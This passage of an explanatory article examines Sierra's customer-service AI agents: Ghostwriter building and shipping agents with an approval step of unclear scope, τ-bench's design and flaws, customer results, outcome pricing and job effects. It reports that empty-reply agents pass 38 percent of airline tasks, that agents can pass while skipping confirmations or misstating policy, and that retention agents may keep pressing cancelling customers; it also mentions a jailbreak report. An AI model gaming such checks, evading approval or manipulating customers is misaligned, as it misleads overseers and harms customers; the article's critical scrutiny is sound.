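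Agents also seem to have become more complicated. In 2024, Bavor said that some skills might need five to ten separate calls to language models. According to ZenML's *Building production grade customer experience agents at enterprise scale*, a summary of a talk by Sierra, a single turn in a conversation may now involve 10 to 15 different models. One risk is that a supplier runs short of capacity and the agent silently switches to another model, which may make different decisions. Sierra's *Model failover* describes the remedy, an ordered list of permitted models for each task.

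### Who checks Ghostwriter?

The biggest change since 2024 is in who builds the agents. Most of the builders then worked at Sierra, but Ghostwriter, which Taylor (2026) announced on 25 March, now does much of the work. It can build from a client's written procedures, call transcripts or photographs of a whiteboard. In September Sierra extended Ghostwriter to the workplace messaging services Slack and Teams, where it now suggests improvements without being asked.

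This could make agents more accurate, because the employees who know about the 45-day exception can add it themselves. Sierra's *How customer teams became software builders* says such changes used to need a "long chain of handoffs and approvals". Some of those approvals probably caught mistakes, though.

According to Sierra's *Ghostwriter* page, clients can review and approve what Ghostwriter has built before anything goes live. In Agent Studio, staff try changes in a private workspace and review them as a team before releasing them.

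Elsewhere, Sierra describes Ghostwriter as having more freedom. *Agents as a Service*, the launch post, first says that Ghostwriter prepares improvements for review, then describes an automatic cycle of "analyzing, improving, testing, and shipping." In Sierra's November funding announcement, the founders wrote that Ghostwriter will "build, test, and deploy" agents. These accounts are compatible if a person approves each release and Ghostwriter does everything else. Sierra doesn't say in any of them whether a client can turn off the approval step.

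The tests Ghostwriter writes have the same weakness as Taylor's checker. If Ghostwriter misreads a refund rule, it may build that mistake into both the agent and the test, and the agent will pass. Clients would be wise to have someone who knows the rules write a few tests separately.

### How does τ-bench test an agent?

Sierra's researchers published their own test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in June 2024. Tau stands for "tool-agent-user". The test uses a fictional shop and a fictional airline, each with a database, a written policy, and tools for reading and changing records. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

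In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one, and returning the bottle saves more. However the conversation went, the agent passes if the final database shows that return and no other change, and if its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

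Yao and colleagues tested 12 models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded 61.2 percent of the time in the shop and 35.2 percent at the airline. Bavor cited these results as a reason to build a more sophisticated system around the models. The results show that such a system was needed in 2024, but not how well Sierra's works, because the researchers tested the models with standard software instead of Sierra's product.

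The researchers examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55 percent of them, the model gave wrong information or entered a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp in an exchange. It chose the wrong action in 25 percent and completed only part of the request in 19 percent.

They also tried removing the written policy. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell by only 4.4 points, so the model seems to have relied mostly on common sense there. At the airline, where the rules are less intuitive, its score fell from 33.2 percent to 10.8 percent. So a company with unusual rules can't assume that an agent is following its policy just because the agent handles ordinary requests well.

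### Why isn't the answer 2 percent?

A company needs an agent to succeed consistently, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. To estimate it, researchers run each task several times and calculate the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in three runs out of four, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so its pass^2 for that task is 50 percent.

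Bavor called the measure "pass@k" in his interview, but that is an older measure of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. He also said that 0.61 to the eighth power is about 25 percent, when it is about 2 percent. The researchers did measure a pass^8 of just under 25 percent for GPT-4o in the shop.

The measured figure can be so much higher because some tasks are much easier than others. Multiplying 0.61 by itself is correct only if every task has the same 61 percent chance of success. If an agent instead always succeeds at 25 tasks out of 100 and succeeds 48 percent of the time at the other 75, its average is still 61 percent. But its pass^8 is about 25 percent, because it completes the 25 easy tasks eight times in a row and almost never does that with the others.

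This helps a company that can tell which requests its agent is likely to fail, because it can send those to employees. But if the agent handles the same mix of tasks and succeeds 61 percent of the time, it will still fail about 390 customers in a thousand conversations.

### Later versions and known flaws

Researchers have since extended the test. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the second version, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecoms tasks where the customer can also use tools, as people do when they troubleshoot a device with technical support. *CAST* (2026) uses τ-trait, a variant with a wider range of customer personalities and 218 tasks, including some in remote healthcare.

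*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports airline scores for 14 models on the original test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 54 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 30 percent. Oddly, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o had a year earlier. The leaderboard ran every model in the same general-purpose agent software, which may explain the difference. That would support Bavor's view that reliability is largely an engineering problem. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both date from August 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

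The airline test also has a serious flaw. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that an agent that sends only empty replies passes 38 percent of the tasks. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. GPT-4o's 2024 score was lower than 38 percent, and a score of 30 percent is lower still.

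Checking the database can also miss mistakes in the conversation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it processed a return without asking for confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. An agent that misstated a refund rule, as Air Canada's chatbot did, could also pass if the database ended up correct and the agent's messages included any required figures.

### What have the founders said about reliability since 2024?

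In February 2024 Bavor told Albergotti that Sierra could reduce hallucinations but that there was "no guarantee". A few months later he told Sequoia Capital that hallucination was "still an unsolved area", despite huge progress. When Taylor and Bavor announced the $30 billion valuation in November 2026, they didn't mention hallucination, errors, or who pays when an agent's mistake costs somebody money. Sierra may lose its fee for a failed conversation, but a wrong promise by the agent could cost the client far more.

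On its Ghostwriter page, Sierra promises to "guarantee agent quality at every stage of development", a much stronger claim than Bavor was willing to make in 2024. Its *Trust and reliability* page more cautiously describes supervisors as a way to mitigate risk. It also lists security and privacy standards that Sierra follows, such as HIPAA for American health data. These standards matter a great deal to hospitals and banks, but they mostly cover how Sierra handles data, so an agent can meet them and still give a wrong answer.

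Independent reports of failures by Sierra's agents are scarce. In *Sierra Agent Security Risks*, the security company Adversa AI points out that the same system reads messages from strangers, remembers customers between conversations and can change their accounts. That is a reason for caution, but not evidence of a breach. The title of Sacra's *Sierra Jailbreak Exposes Guardrail Failures* does refer to a jailbreak, which means getting a model to ignore its rules.

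The lack of reports is only weak evidence that failures are rare, because customer service conversations are private and neither Sierra nor its clients have much reason to publicise mistakes. Air Canada's error became famous because Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the refund for 15 months.

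## What have Sierra's customers got from their agents?

Companies that use Sierra's agents mostly report the share of conversations the agent finishes without an employee, usually around 70 percent, and an average satisfaction rating of about 4.5 out of 5. Nearly all of these figures come from Sierra or from clients it features in its marketing. They are good evidence that the agents take a lot of work off employees, but weaker evidence that they solve customers' problems.

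### The four launch customers

The WeightWatchers agent helps members choose meals and manage their memberships. In February 2024 Sierra reported that the agent handled almost 70 percent of sessions and that members rated it 4.6 out of 5. A week later Taylor told Albergotti that it handled over 70 percent of conversations.

Sierra's *How WeightWatchers embraces AI to engage members with empathy, at scale* reports that the WeightWatchers agent reached nearly 70 percent "containment" in its first week, meaning it handled that share of cases without a person. At the top of the page, Sierra calls the figure a resolution rate. The customer care team had planned to pause the agent for review after each batch of about a hundred inquiries, but they liked the first transcripts so much that they kept it running. Sierra still features WeightWatchers, but the page has no date, so it doesn't prove that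 the company is still a client.

OluKai, a Hawaiian-inspired shoe brand, launched its agent in time for the 2023 holiday sales. The agent handled over half of customer cases and scored 4.5 out of 5. Sierra later put the resolution rate at about 70 percent. An OluKai supervisor estimates that 75 percent of requests are common ones, such as missing orders and returns, so the agent may already be handling most of the routine work. The company has since added a Sierra agent for a sister brand, melin, which Sierra says took under two weeks to launch.

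Sonos, which makes wireless speakers, gave its agent the harder work of helping customers set up speakers, reconnect them after moving a router, and add music services. The agent asks about the equipment, collects diagnostic information, and takes the customer through the steps. Sierra gives no resolution or satisfaction figures for this work. It still listed Sonos as a customer in November 2025. Sonos now offers a generative AI chatbot around the clock, but that alone doesn't show that Sierra built it.

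SiriusXM, the satellite radio company, calls its agent Harmony. A subscriber whose car radio has stopped working can ask Harmony to send the radio a refresh signal by satellite. Harmony also takes payments, and it can interpret "Where can I find Howard?" as a question about Howard Stern's channel. According to Sierra, Harmony at first handled only a portion of the company's chat cases. SiriusXM later became the first company to adopt Sierra's system for remembering customers between conversations. When Sierra announced this, it called Harmony chat SiriusXM's "highest-rated, lowest-effort customer service channel", but gave no scores.

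At least two of the four companies later expanded their use of Sierra. This is probably better evidence that the agents work than the satisfaction scores are, because companies can be polite in a supplier's case study but have less reason to buy more of something that isn't working.

### From sandals to banks

Sierra's early customers mostly sold consumer products and subscriptions. By 2025 they included financial technology companies such as SoFi, Ramp and Brex. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra raises $350M in funding at $10B valuation* (2025) reports that Sierra had hundreds of customers by June 2025, more than half of them with annual sales above $1 billion. In November 2026 Sierra named JPMorganChase, HSBC, Prudential Financial, Cigna and Sutter Health among its clients.

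The agents' work has also changed. *Sierra Raises $950M at $15B Valuation, Eyes Transformation Beyond Customer Support* (Nicastro, 2026) describes agents that process insurance claims and refinance mortgages. A mistake in either could cost a customer far more than a mistake in a shoe return.

Sierra said in May 2026 that it served more than 40 percent of the Fortune 50, the 50 American companies with the highest revenue. By November the figure was 46 percent, or 23 companies. That is impressive less than three years after Sierra's launch, but a small trial counts the same as a national phone line. SiriusXM was already one of Sierra's named customers when Harmony handled only some of its chats. A better measure would be the share of each company's customer conversations that go through Sierra.

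Some of the results that clients and Sierra have published are below.

| Company | Finished without an employee | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| WeightWatchers | almost 70% | 4.6 out of 5 |
| OluKai | about 70% | 4.5 out of 5 |
| Singtel (telecoms) | over 70% | not given |
| Casper (mattresses) | 74% | over 20% higher than for employees |
| Wilson (sports equipment) | 77% | not given |
| Sun & Ski Sports | not given | 90%, against 68% for transferred cases |
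| Blue Shield of California | not given | 4.4 out of 5 |

The Wilson figure comes from Sierra's *How Wilson® applies a century of craftsmanship to its consumer experiences*, and the Casper figures come from Mancuso's first-hand account in *Achieving Sustainable Customer Service Through AI at Casper*. Sierra says Blue Shield's score is for a voice agent that serves members at one large employer.

These companies probably aren't typical, because clients with poor results rarely appear in case studies. Nicastro cites an industry benchmark of 40 percent of inquiries resolved without an employee, well below the figures in the table. But the benchmark mixes different companies and products, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to Sierra.

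### Does a finished conversation mean a solved problem?

Mancuso defines Casper's 74 percent as inquiries "resolved entirely by the AI agent without human intervention." An outsider can verify from the records that no human intervened, but not that the inquiry was resolved. No employee steps in when a customer believes a wrong answer, or gets annoyed and closes the window. Both cases may count as successes unless the company checks what happened next.

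Sonos has a better way to check, a Customer Effort Score that takes into account how often a customer has been in touch, whether they called twice about the same problem, and data from the speakers themselves. If someone's speaker is still silent after the agent has finished, the score should reflect that. Comparing scores from before and after Sonos introduced its agent would be more informative than any figure in the table, but Sierra's account of Sonos doesn't include this comparison.

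Satisfaction scores have a different weakness: they only cover customers who answer the survey. A customer who gave up halfway through a conversation may never see it.

Comparisons with employees are also unfair to the employees. Bavor acknowledged to Sequoia Capital that people "often get the hardest cases", including customers whom the agent hands over because they have become angry. This could explain the whole gap between Sun & Ski's scores. Suppose its agent and its employees are equally good, and each satisfies 90 percent of customers with easy requests and 68 percent of those with hard ones. If the agent takes all the easy requests and employees take the rest, the agent will score 90 and the employees 68, as Sierra reports. The agent might still be better than the employees, but we can't tell from these scores.

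A fairer test would assign similar customers to an agent or an employee at random, then check a week later whether the problem had gone away. The best-known independent field study in customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, looked at a different use of AI. It followed 5,172 support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. This is strong evidence that AI can help employees answer customers, but a person still read every suggestion before using it.

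### Do customers want this?

Bavor guessed that out of a hundred people, probably none would say they like customer service chatbots, while perhaps all would say they like ChatGPT. Surveys have found resistance, though less than he guessed. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64 percent said they would prefer that companies not use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Most of them had probably only dealt with older chatbots, so opinions may have changed since.

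The clearest benefit to customers is speed. Bavor said that when people report a bad experience with customer service, 65 percent of the time they complain that it took too long. OluKai's employees usually reply within 2 to 48 hours, while its agent replies at once, even at two in the morning. Sun & Ski's agent handled thousands of conversations outside working hours in three months. Many of those customers would otherwise have waited until the next day, so even an ordinary agent would have been an improvement.

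Customers welcome an agent less when it keeps them from reaching an employee who could help. Taylor hopes that people will eventually complain about having to talk to a person instead of an AI, but he told Albergotti in 2024, "I don't think we're there". Companies could test whether customers prefer an agent by offering both an agent and an employee, with similar waiting times, and counting which one customers choose.

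### What would Guardian save?

Guardian Life, an American insurer, is giving Sierra one of the largest jobs whose size has been published. According to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026), the two companies have signed a multi-year deal covering about a million calls a year to check dental benefits, as well as payments and questions about claims. Guardian announced the deal on 5 November, so there are no results yet, and it hasn't published any targets or financial terms.

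Checking benefits suits an agent because the caller wants a fact, such as whether a plan covers a crown, and the answer is usually in the insurer's records. But a wrong answer could leave a patient with a large bill, which they might not find out about until after the treatment.

Sierra would normally charge by outcome. Bavor told Sequoia Capital that an average customer service call costs $12 or $13. Suppose Guardian's calls cost $12.50 each, the agent finishes 70 percent of them, and Sierra charges $3 for each call the agent finishes. The $3 price is invented, and the 70 percent comes from other clients.

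| | Employees only | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the agent finishes | none | 700,000 × $3 = $2.1 million |
| Calls employees handle | 1,000,000 × $12.50 = $12.5 million | 300,000 × $12.50 = $3.75 million |
| Total | $12.5 million | $5.85 million |

Guardian would save $6.65 million a year, or 53 percent. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the calls left for employees would be harder and take longer. If those calls cost $20 each, they would account for $6 million of the original $12.5 million, and the saving would fall to $4.4 million. To save anything, Guardian would also have to reduce its staffing costs or give its employees other useful work.

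If some of the 700,000 finished calls weren't solved, and each of those callers phoned again and reached an employee, every repeat call would cost Guardian another $12.50 in the simpler version of the example. The company would still save money until about 532,000 callers had to phone again, or 76 percent of the calls the agent supposedly finished. No sensible insurer would tolerate that for long, but a client can save money with an agent that fails most of the people it talks to, so savings are very poor evidence that customers got help.

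### Who decides that a problem is solved?

Taylor told Albergotti in 2024 that under Sierra's outcome-based pricing, clients pay only when Sierra fully resolves the issue and pay nothing if a person has to take over.

Sierra's later descriptions of its pricing include more exceptions. *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, from December 2024, says that unresolved conversations are free "in most cases". If an agent only greets callers and directs them to the right department, Sierra may charge for every conversation. Solving a long technical problem can count as a different outcome from answering a quick question. Eighteen months later, Sierra acknowledged in *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) that this kind of pricing is harder to run than subscriptions.

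Sierra and the client agree in advance on what counts as an outcome. The customer has no part in that agreement, and neither post explains how Sierra counts a customer who stops replying, who might have got an answer that worked or might have given up. If silence counts as a resolution, Sierra gets paid in both cases, and the client avoids the cost of a call.

The client has reason to object to false resolutions, because it pays for each one and may lose a customer who is worth far more than the $12.50 it saved. Outcome-based pricing is still better for clients than paying for software that nobody uses, and it gives Sierra a reason to keep improving an agent after the sale. A contract could deal with much of the problem by counting a case as solved only if the customer doesn't come back about it within, say, seven days.

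### Who benefits when a subscriber stays?

The incentives are more awkward when a client's customer wants to cancel, because persuading a subscriber to stay is one of the outcomes Sierra charges for. Several clients were already using Sierra's agents for these conversations in 2024. Bavor said the agents ask how the customer uses the service, then make an offer, or sometimes several in a carefully chosen order.

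Some customers will benefit. A person who pays for a plan they barely use might be glad to hear about a cheaper one, and Bavor argues that an agent will ask patient questions where a hurried employee might not. But an agent doesn't work shifts, so it can keep making offers for as long as the customer keeps replying. If its maker is paid only when the customer stays, the maker has a financial reason to have it make another offer rather than let the customer leave quickly. Sierra promises on its website to "maximize satisfaction and revenue", but those aims conflict when a customer has already decided to leave.

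It's also hard to know whether the agent, Harmony, kept any subscribers from cancelling. In its *Q2 2026 Sirius XM Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2026), SiriusXM reported that its cancellation rate had fallen to about 1.4 percent, the lowest in its history. Its chief executive, Jennifer Witz, credited a programme called continuous service, along with fewer subscriber losses related to vehicles and unpaid bills. Harmony may have helped too, but nobody could tell from the overall rate.

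A client could find out how many subscribers the agent saves by letting a random group of customers cancel without hearing any offers. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 customers stay after talking to the agent, while 200 of every 1,000 in the other group change their minds on their own. The agent would have saved 100 subscribers, but under a contract that counts everyone who stays, the client would pay Sierra for 300. Sierra itself wrote in 2026 that if an outcome can't be clearly attributed to the software, "you'll get into an endless debate."

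The simplest protection for customers would be a rule that the agent makes at most one offer and then cancels when asked. This would cost Sierra and its clients some revenue, so a client would have to insist on it.

### What happens to the people who used to answer?

Taylor has been fairly open about job losses. He told Albergotti that when an AI answers 70 percent of conversations, "there's probably a person on the other side that's getting less traffic." He added that call-centre workers stay in the job for well under two years on average, and that some have to handle eight chats at once. He hoped that better jobs would replace these, and cited a client whose quality-control staff now call themselves "AI architects" and spend their time shaping how the agent behaves. His model for such jobs is the Salesforce administrator, a role that many people without technical training have moved into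 mid-career.

Such jobs exist, but there can't be nearly as many of them as the jobs they replace. If each of the 700,000 calls in the Guardian example takes ten minutes, the agent does the work of about 65 full-time employees. Hiring 65 architects instead would wipe out most of the saving, and probably all, since architects should earn more.

Clients usually say that their employees now have time for harder cases. OluKai's team used to aim to close 150 tickets a day and now has a lower target. Guardian's strategy chief said the deal would let staff focus on cases that need human judgment. Sun & Ski said it hired no seasonal customer service staff for the winter, even though its online sales had grown. By that account, the agent took the place of temporary hires rather than existing employees.

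That fits the wider evidence. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. The study can't prove that AI caused the decline, and it covers far more than Sierra's clients, but it suggests that employers first cut jobs by hiring fewer people.

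Taylor compared the change to the arrival of cash machines, though he admitted that he didn't know that history very well. American banks kept employing large numbers of tellers for decades, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. But teller numbers have fallen sharply since about 2010, as customers started banking on their phones. Customer service could follow the same path if cheap agents lead companies to offer much more help, as Bavor expects, and some of those extra conversations need a person.

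The architect's job may not last either, because Ghostwriter now suggests corrections itself, which leaves the architect to approve them.
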